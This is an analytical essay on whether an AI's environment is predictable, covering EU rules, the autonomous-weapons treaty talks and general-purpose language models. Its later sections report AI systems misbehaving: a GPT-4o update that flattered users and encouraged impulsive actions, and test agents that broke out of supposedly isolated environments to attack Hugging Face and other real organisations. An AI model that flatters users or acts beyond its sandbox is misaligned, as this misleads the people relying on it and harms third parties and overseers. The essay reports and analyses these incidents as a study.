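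The wording about feedback also leaves a gap. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A company that retrains its model by hand every January seems to fall outside that description, although its training data can contain the same feedback loop. The hospital in the example also seems to fall outside it, because it retrained its model in a separate step each time. However, Article 15(4) requires all high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people, and a regulator could use this broader duty instead.

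None of this binds providers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the later group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

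### A criterion for models that change

For a model that developers can retrain, a better version of the predictability criterion might require that the environment change slowly compared with the rate at which trustworthy labels arrive, and that someone check each update before release. This would allow spam filters, which the original criterion would exclude, and would reject the hypothetical hospital alarm, whose environment looked stable. It is also easier to apply, because a regulator cannot know what next year's patients will be like but can find out how many days pass before a hospital confirms a diagnosis, who confirms it and whether that person saw the model's alert.

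The results for the earlier cases are mixed:

| Case | When developers learn the correct answer | Time to check an update first |
|---|---|---|
| Flu estimates | After one to three weeks | Yes |
| Prices of houses bought for resale | After months, when the house sells | Yes, but the market moves on |
| Lawsuits over insurance in Florida | Often after years | Yes, but the law may have changed |
| Sepsis alarm | Often within days, but treatment affects the outcome | Yes |
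| Controller of a damaged aircraft | Within a fraction of a second | No |

The aircraft satisfies the first condition better than any other case, since its sensors measure the response to every command almost immediately. It fails the second because nobody can review a new controller while the aircraft is falling. The FAA treats learning AI separately for the same reason. The limit on adaptive commands described earlier would only partly replace a review.

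The second condition may be too strict for flu estimates. An inaccurate estimate does little immediate harm, so a formal review of each of ARGO's weekly refits would take more effort than it is worth. The condition should therefore be stricter where an update could do more harm, as in EASA's limits on safety-critical functions.

The two conditions also conflict, because the environment keeps changing while people check. In the earlier comparison with the mail provider, the hospital's error was 0.19, and each labelled example added 0.0001. During a 60-day check, 600 examples arrive and the error rises by 0.06. If the new version then stays in service for a year, another 3,650 examples raise the error by 0.37, to about 0.62. Releasing a version every three months would keep it to about 0.34.

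But even a 60-day check would be too short to test the model thoroughly. If one labelled patient in ten has the disease, the hospital would have only 60 true cases, compared with the 400 that the patient monitor needed. The hospital could pool its cases with those of other hospitals, but their patients or definitions of the disease might differ from its own. Otherwise it must accept either an old model or a poorly tested one.

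Checks can also miss problems or measure the wrong thing. Waymo updated its software for freeway construction zones in June 2026, but eight more of its cars entered closed lanes that autumn. Tests measured the wrong thing in the case of a GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Developers can reduce the damage from a bad update by keeping the previous version ready to restore, and the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for doing so.

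Restoring the previous version helps only if the update caused the problem. If the environment has changed abruptly, the previous version is even more out of date. A hospital that comfortably met both conditions before March 2020 would still have had no data from Covid patients to train on, and for the first weeks it would have needed doctors who could work without the alarm.

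## Autonomous weapons and the proposed ban on unpredictable ones

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict where and how armies use the others. The treaty would make a version of the predictability criterion part of international law. The criterion is hardest to satisfy in war, because an enemy has a strong incentive to make a weapon's surroundings unpredictable.

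ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. This excludes a drone whose operator chooses every target. An autonomous weapon's sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the attack. The definition does not require a learned model, so it includes landmines, whose target profile is only pressure from above.

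### What a commander has to foresee

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three main rules for attacks. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if circumstances change.

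A commander who fires an ordinary missile at a bridge applies these rules to one strike, but one who releases an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (updated March 2026) states that the commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The commander must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints on both the weapon and its environment.

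### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also recommended banning those that target people and limiting all the rest. The October 2025 paper sets out the legal reasoning. The March 2026 edition repeats the proposal in slightly different words, calling for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

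The added word "functioning" matters for learned models. Engineers may be unable to explain how a weapon's neural network recognises missiles, but if the weapon can fire only at fast, low objects over an empty sea, its effects are easy to predict. The 2021 wording would probably allow this weapon. A strict reading of the 2026 wording could ban it, although "sufficiently" allows a milder reading.

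The limits on other weapons apply mainly to the deployment environment:

| Limit | How it helps a commander to predict the effects |
|---|---|
| Types of target | The profile matches only objects whose military status rarely changes |
| Duration | Conditions have less time to change after the last check |
| Area | There are fewer places and objects to know about |
| Scale, such as the number of attacks | A wrong assessment can cause only a few wrong strikes |
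| Situations of use | With no civilians present, many mistakes become harmless to them |

The ICRC adds a requirement for human supervision, so that someone can stop the weapon if conditions depart from what the commander expected.

The limit on targets depends on the legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and objects that become military objectives by use. A bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers and turn back into a civilian object when they get off. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives such a bus as an example of the danger. For a learned model, this is a concept shift, because the bus looks the same from the air but the correct answer has changed. The shift may happen several times a day. Restricting the weapon to tanks and warships removes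 most such cases but not all, since a tank's crew may be surrendering.

### A ship's gun and a drone over a town

Most autonomous weapons in use already operate under limits like these. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

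Suppose a ship's automatic gun fires only at objects within two kilometres that approach at an altitude below 100 metres and a speed above 200 metres per second. Hardly anything civilian flies that low and fast. An officer can check the radar before switching the gun to automatic and switch it back when the attack is over. Supervision during the attack adds little, because the missile reaches the ship within ten seconds of coming within range.

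Suppose a drone searches a town for military lorries for four hours. It recognises 90% of them and mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for them. If it examines 10 military lorries and 1,990 civilian vehicles, it will attack nine of the lorries and about ten civilian vehicles. More than half its strikes will hit civilian vehicles, even though the model classifies more than 99% of all the vehicles correctly.

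The commander could instead send the same drone to a single road for ten minutes, just after a scout has seen a convoy there. If it examines eight military lorries and 12 civilian vehicles, it will attack about seven of the lorries and, on average, 0.06 civilian vehicles, or about one civilian vehicle every 17 missions. The model is the same in both missions, so testing it alone could not show which mission would be lawful and which disastrous.

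Duration and area matter for another reason, which is that a commander's information goes out of date. Suppose scouts have confirmed that a street is empty of civilians, and that in any ten minutes there is a 2% chance of somebody coming back. If streets and periods are independent, the chance that civilians return to at least one street before the mission ends is:

| | Ten minutes | Four hours |
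|---|---|---|
| One street | 2% | 38% |
| Ten streets | 18% | Over 99% |

Even narrow defensive weapons have killed people by mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the battery had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Its criteria for identifying such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the investigators concluded that they should have been much tighter, based on the threat from Iraq. The crew supervising the battery had very little time to question the classification.

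### Three meanings of predictability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguished three kinds of predictability in military systems. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task compared with its tests or earlier uses. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate its individual actions. Outcome predictability is how far they can anticipate the effects of using it.

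He gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone works flawlessly, nobody outside can predict which way it will turn, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Some operational unpredictability is therefore unavoidable in any autonomous system, since people use such systems partly to deal with situations they cannot foresee.

A weapon can be technically predictable and still have unpredictable effects. A landmine does the same thing every time someone steps on it, and its mechanism is easy to explain, but nobody knows who will step on it or in which decade. A ship's gun that uses a neural network has a mechanism that is hard to understand, but its effects over an empty sea are predictable. A ban that tested only the technology would allow the mine and might forbid the gun, even though the law of war is concerned mostly with outcomes.

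Armies can measure a weapon's technical predictability on a test range. Outcome predictability also depends on who is nearby when the weapon is used, which the manufacturer cannot know. Except in extreme cases, a weapon can therefore be called predictable or unpredictable only in a particular setting. The ICRC's 2021 wording allows for this by covering weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way.

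### An enemy who adapts

Deploying an autonomous weapon can make a stable environment unpredictable, because the enemy adapts to the weapon. An inspector might study a road for a year and call it stable because military and civilian lorries look different all year round. Nobody had a reason to disguise a lorry during that year, but once a weapon starts destroying lorries that look military, the enemy will change how they look. Spammers adapt to email filters in the same way, though the result is usually just an unwanted message.

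Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers from a US defence research programme spent several days training a detector to recognise approaching people by having a squad of marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight marines to reach it without being recognised, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The marines needed no technical knowledge of the detector to defeat it, though this is an anecdote about a prototype, not a controlled experiment.

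A test score is an average over the conditions in the test, but an enemy who can choose the conditions will choose those in which the model makes the most errors. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of tanks under ordinary camouflage nets and 20% of tanks under heat-blocking covers. If nine tanks in ten use nets and the rest use covers, it recognises 87.5% overall. After the first losses the enemy puts covers on every tank, and the figure drops to 20%. Worst-case accuracy is therefore a better guide than the average, but testers can calculate it only for the tricks they have thought of.

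If deception makes a weapon miss a tank, the problem is military, not legal. But deception can also lead to mistaken strikes, for example if the enemy sets up dummy tanks next to a block of flats. Civilians adapt as well. Drivers who fear drones may come to resemble military convoys by travelling at night without headlights.

The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, deliberate countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Such tests are better than those on a stable range, but passing them shows only how a weapon performs against the opponents in the exercise.

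Limits on how a weapon is used are harder for an adaptive enemy to defeat than a test score is. An enemy can make the score less reliable by disguising a lorry, but cannot turn a ten-minute mission into a four-hour one. A limit on area is less secure, because a false satellite-navigation signal can lead a weapon out of its permitted zone while it still calculates that it is inside. A robotaxi's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, has the same advantage over a test score when its boundary is easy to observe, and nobody is trying to move that boundary.

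### Weapons that learn

An army might respond to an adaptive enemy by letting its weapons adapt too. The ICRC objects most strongly to weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation. It argues that users cannot understand or predict such a weapon well enough to control its effects, which may make it indiscriminate by nature and so already illegal.

Many states must review new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article was written with bombs and shells in mind, and these do not change after the review.

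GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a provisional draft by experts from states that belong to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or what effects it is expected to have. Retraining a target classifier would normally qualify. Under the draft, a weapon also must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

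It is unclear whether a weapon needs another review if it keeps to its assigned area, time and list of targets but goes on adjusting how it recognises a tank. Its mission parameters have arguably not changed, so the answer would depend on whether learning counts as a modification and how much learning is significant. If every adjustment counted, the weapon would have to stay under review for as long as it kept learning.

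The draft also doesn't list a change of environment as a reason for a new review. An army could move a weapon from an empty desert to a town without changing its software. The draft's general duty to conduct reviews "as applicable" throughout a weapon's life might cover the move, but the predictability criterion would require a new assessment every time the environment changed.

An updated weapon can perform better on one measure but be more dangerous on another. Suppose an army's drones recognise 90% of enemy tanks, but only 40% once the enemy starts hiding them under farm tarpaulins. The army retrains the drones on pictures of covered tanks, which brings the rate back to 90%. But the drones now mistake 4% of covered farm trailers for tanks, up from 0.5%, so a drone that examines 200 of these trailers would attack about eight instead of one. If the army reviewed only the share of tanks recognised,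 it would approve the update.

Reliable labels are also scarce. A drone that destroys a covered vehicle may also destroy the evidence of what it was, and the army may not control the ground where the wreck lies. If the army records every explosion as a destroyed tank, the next version will learn to treat earlier mistakes as correct. Reviewers also have little time. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and a review takes a month, each version is out of date before anyone approves it. Armies could review a range of permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, but they would have to anticipate what the enemy will do.

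### The case against a new ban

Russia and the United States are among the states that consider existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and thought such weapons could reduce harm. He accepted that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

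The argument that existing law is sufficient has some force against a ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC says humanitarian law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, so a treaty repeating this rule would mainly make it clearer. The argument is weaker against the ICRC's other proposals, since existing law does not set a maximum duration or confine autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The dispute over whether a new treaty is necessary is therefore largely about the proposed limits and the proposed ban on targeting people.

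Another objection is that "unpredictable" has no measurable threshold. In the final week of the experts' talks, their chair acknowledged that some delegations did not think terms such as predictability were agreed in law or had a shared meaning, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Setting a numerical threshold would not solve the problem, because an army would need about 3,000 realistic trial strikes without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one strike in 1,000 is wrong, and the result would be valid only while the enemy behaved as it did in the trials.

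Like predictability, proportionality has no numerical threshold. Military lawyers can still apply it because they are judging a particular attack at a known place and time. A ban on a class of weapons has to be applied when the weapon is made, and a vague standard is harder to apply at that stage. Limits in minutes, square kilometres and numbers of attacks are easier to state and to check afterwards, though there is no agreed figure for any of them.

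Human soldiers are unpredictable too. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav forces used dummy tanks to draw strikes from NATO pilots.

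These cases are good evidence against demanding perfect predictability from a machine, but they do not show that a machine would do better than a person. A fair comparison would need the rate of wrong strikes by machines and by people under the same conditions, and Anews notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. The alternative to an autonomous weapon may also be a missile fired at a target a person has chosen, or no attack at all.

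Drones that run the same software may also all make the same mistake around the same time, as a fleet of robotaxis can. An army would reduce this danger by limiting how many attacks each drone can make before a person checks the results, and it would not need to predict the mistake to do so.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. From 2024 to September 2026, the convention's experts worked on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

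The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances, though it did not use the word "predictability". This test concerns outcomes and depends on where the weapon is used. Under the draft, states were also to ensure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The draft confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, but set no numerical limits on an operation's duration or size.

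A new draft in July 2026 kept the prohibition and added a requirement that the functions for finding and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable. It also called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC welcomed these parts but objected that the draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to military objectives by nature and did not ban weapons that target people.

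The experts adopted their final report by consensus early on 5 September, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility over the exercise of human judgement.

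The final report still restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and affirms the need for human control and judgement. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the United Nations meeting that the report's safety measures depend on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than one of predictability, since a commander may understand that the effects in a town are uncertain. Türkiye also recorded reservations, saying, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text created no new obligations and that each state would conduct legal reviews under its existing duties.

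In November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with this report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed.

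The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules.

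Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable weapons. Supporters of a treaty could also take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The month before, 163 states in one of its committees had backed a call for negotiations. States could negotiate a treaty there without the United States and Russia, but it would not bind those two countries unless they joined.

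## Language models deployed without a fixed domain

The flu model, the sepsis alarm and the autonomous drone each had one job, so an inspector could at least ask whether the conditions for that job were predictable. A general-purpose language model has no single job. Its developers train it to predict how a passage continues, train it further to give helpful answers, and then release it for general use. One user asks it to correct a school essay, another describes a chest pain, and a third lets it run commands on a company's computers.

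Nobody declares an operational design domain (ODD) for a general-purpose language model. Developers publish lists of forbidden uses, but these do not state the conditions in which the model works. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, journal article, January 2026) explains that developers have no specification against which to verify such a model, because it has no single task or distribution of inputs. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by April 2025, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit them all.

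The criterion still works for a language model with a narrow use. A company that uses a model only to route complaints to one of five departments has given it a domain, and can test it there like any other classifier. But when a developer releases a model for every purpose, its deployment environment is the whole world, which is never predictable, so the model always fails the criterion.

### What can count as new to a language model

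An inspector might instead ask whether a particular request lies outside the training distribution. That requires knowing the training data, which developers largely keep secret. Often they do not even publish the cutoff, the date the data end. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, used four models released in 2026, and only Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a stated data cutoff. For the spam-filter bound described earlier, measuring how far apart the two mailboxes are requires a sample of emails from both, but outsiders who study a language model usually have samples only of users' requests, not of the training data.

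Even the developer would have to decide which training data to compare a request with. A chatbot learns from general text, then from examples of ideal answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and an algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. A request may resemble much of the general text but nothing in the later stages.

Literal novelty is not a useful criterion either, because nearly every request is new word for word. If a writer has just ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-word requests, far more than any training set could contain. Judging novelty by subject doesn't help, because the web touches on almost everything and so almost no request would count as new.

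Researchers can test for novelty in two narrower senses, by using material created after the training data ended or by inventing tasks and keeping them secret.

### Before and after the training cutoff

The passage of time can cause a concept shift. The correct answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" changed on 20 January 2025, although the question stayed the same. A frozen model will give the old answer unless it can look up the news, as the AI forecasters described earlier do. The gap between a model's training cutoff and the questions it receives can be long. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested five leading models on questions that closed 19 to 35 months or more after the models' stated cutoffs.

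*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares forecasts on questions from either side of the cutoff. For the older questions, the researchers told the models to disregard what they knew about the outcome. They measured errors with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

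| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Models, average | 0.11 | 0.24 |

People found the older and newer questions about equally hard, so difficulty does not explain the models' higher error on the newer ones. The error also jumped at each model's cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. On the newer questions, the models were about as accurate as the people. Their scores on the older questions were too good because the models used memorized outcomes despite the instruction. A buyer who relied on those scores would have expected less than half the error that the models make on new questions.

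Such a test can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Claude Opus fell from second to ninth place when the researchers counted only questions from after the cutoffs, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the second ranking used only 94 questions.

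*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on repairing 534 faults in the Linux operating system. The models' repairs matched the human developers' up to 25% more often for faults that the developers had fixed before the models' training cutoff. Two repairs matched only if they had the same structure and logic. The models stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their repairs closely matched the developers'. Because a repair can stop a crash without matching the developers' repair, the higher match rate for older faults is better evidence that the models recall published repairs than that they are worse at making new ones.

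Other studies find no drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions that required several steps of reasoning, based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers also blanked out words in the summaries of such papers and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy on this task fell after the cutoff for all six models tested, by between 0.7 and 5.3 points. The drop therefore depended on whether a model could answer by recalling a text word for word.

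Results on professional questions are similar. In *ORQA* (2026), 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions based on newer sources as on those based on older ones, although GPT-5.4 had only three newer-source questions to answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no visible decline on recent licensing exams for doctors and dentists.

These results are evidence against treating the training cutoff as the limit of a language model's domain, but they come from subjects in which correct answers rarely change. A theorem proved in 2023 is still true in 2026, and most medical knowledge stays correct for more than a year. The results provide little evidence about subjects like tax law, where a model may reason as well as before and still give the wrong answer because the law has changed.

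A model can also misclassify unfamiliar material as false. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish genuine references from made-up ones. They wrongly flagged genuine papers much more often if the papers had appeared after the models' training cutoff. The paper concludes that language models do not recognize their own cutoffs. A language model often has no boundary to check its input against, whereas a robotaxi can compare its position with a map of where it may drive.

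### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, deals with undisclosed training data by inventing new tasks. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win.

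The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols in the games. To check that the games differed from each other, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private ones harder and unlike the public ones.

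Experience with its earlier puzzles, which use numbers to represent colours, had made the foundation cautious. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours, although its instructions contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation took this as strong evidence that Gemini's training data contained many such puzzles.

A game's score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level it is roughly

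(human actions / AI actions)²,

so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system could reach that score by completing only the first of five levels in every game, with about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it on their first encounter.

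Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

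The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The higher score may be a better guide for a customer who will use the same features. Either way, a regulator would have to approve a combination of model and harness, because the harness affects the score so much. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

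These scores are evidence against banning a model merely because its training did not cover a situation. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules without retraining and kept track of them in a compact notation of its own. But of the three properties that make an environment predictable, the games lack only coverage, which the player can supply by trying things out. The games are stable, because their rules never change during play, and perfectly regular, because the same action in the same state always has the same result.

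Players can also experiment in these games with little consequence. A wrong move adds only a few actions, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A hospital cannot give a patient a drug to find out what it does and then reverse the effects. Success at these games is weak evidence of how a system will perform where mistakes do lasting harm, rules change partway through, or the outcome depends on chance. ARC Prize notes that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

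It is also uncertain how new the games were to Astra. The public games had been available for months before its release, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra's training included similar ones. The differences between the public and private games reduce this concern but do not remove it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can change how a language model behaves even if users' requests stay the same. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

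OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company normally develops several training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

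An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose training rewards each answer with

(1 − w) · quality + w · approval,

where w is the weight on user approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher reward as long as w is below one-third. If w starts at 0.30, two separate changes that each add 0.03 are both safe by themselves. Together they raise it to 0.36, and training now favours flattery.

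OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results before the release, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well in it. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the other results, and later called this the wrong decision.

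The retraining caused the problem that week, so an inspection of the deployment environment alone would have found nothing wrong. But the environment had also been changing, more slowly. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone who wants a title for a poem, so this change in use made the fault more dangerous, and the tests did not yet account for it.

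Restoring the old version worked because the users were still much the same as before the update. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its measurements looked good. This gives more weight to human judgement, which had been more accurate than the measurements, but one case does not show how often such judgements would block a good update.

### Test environments that were not closed

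A language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or visiting websites, is called an agent. Developers often test agents in isolated environments so that harmful actions have no effect outside them. Such tests ought to be an easy case for the predictability criterion, because the developer builds the whole environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI later based an evaluation for its next model on the Hugging Face incident, according to its *GPT-6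 Astra*.

Restricting a system to a closed environment works only if the environment is actually closed. The developers had assessed an environment without real victims, but the agents were acting in one that included other companies' computers. The boundary was also harder to observe than Waymo's freeway limit. OpenAI discovered its agents' likely role only on 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

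Small risks add up over many runs and failures can cluster, as in a fleet of robotaxis. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages, so a risk estimate based on testing one agent at a time could be badly wrong.

Barriers that contained one model may not contain a more capable one, so a developer cannot certify an environment as closed once and rely on that certification for every later model. The incidents do not show how often isolation fails, because nobody has published how many comparable tests stayed closed. But they do show that developers should check isolation independently rather than assume it.

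### Predicting which tasks a system will get right

Researchers in the predictable AI programme propose that users ask whether anyone can predict which tasks a system will get right, instead of whether its environment is predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) introduced the proposal, and Zhou and colleagues develop it in the 2026 article. They argue that predicting a system's successes is often easier than predicting its environment. For example, someone may be able to predict whether a car will arrive safely even though nobody can predict every pedestrian's movements during the journey.

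The main example is six imaginary driverless cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's failures depend mostly on how winding the road is, while another's follow no simple pattern. In an extreme version, the first car fails on every road above a certain windingness and succeeds on all others, while the second fails at random. Both cars would have the same average test score, but an operator who keeps the first off winding roads can still use it for 62.5% of journeys without a failure. The second will fail on 37.5% of journeys wherever the operator sends it.

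Zhou and colleagues call a model that makes such predictions an assessor. It learns from past tasks and whether the system succeeded at them. A system's unpredictability is then the lowest error that any assessor of a chosen type can achieve:

unpredictability = min over assessors of the average of (p̂ − v)²,

where p̂ is the predicted probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the Brier score again. It is zero for the first car, if the assessor knows how winding the road is, and 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.23 for the second. The operator can then choose a threshold and use the system only for tasks whose predicted chance of success is above it.

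A predictable system may still be useless, since one that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. An assessor's accuracy can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that sends complaints to one of five departments at random and is right 20% of the time. They put its predictability at 20%, but an assessor that always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time. Misleading accuracy is more dangerous when the system is good. If a model answers 99% of medical questions correctly, an assessor that always predicts success is 99% accurate but identifies none of the wrong answers.

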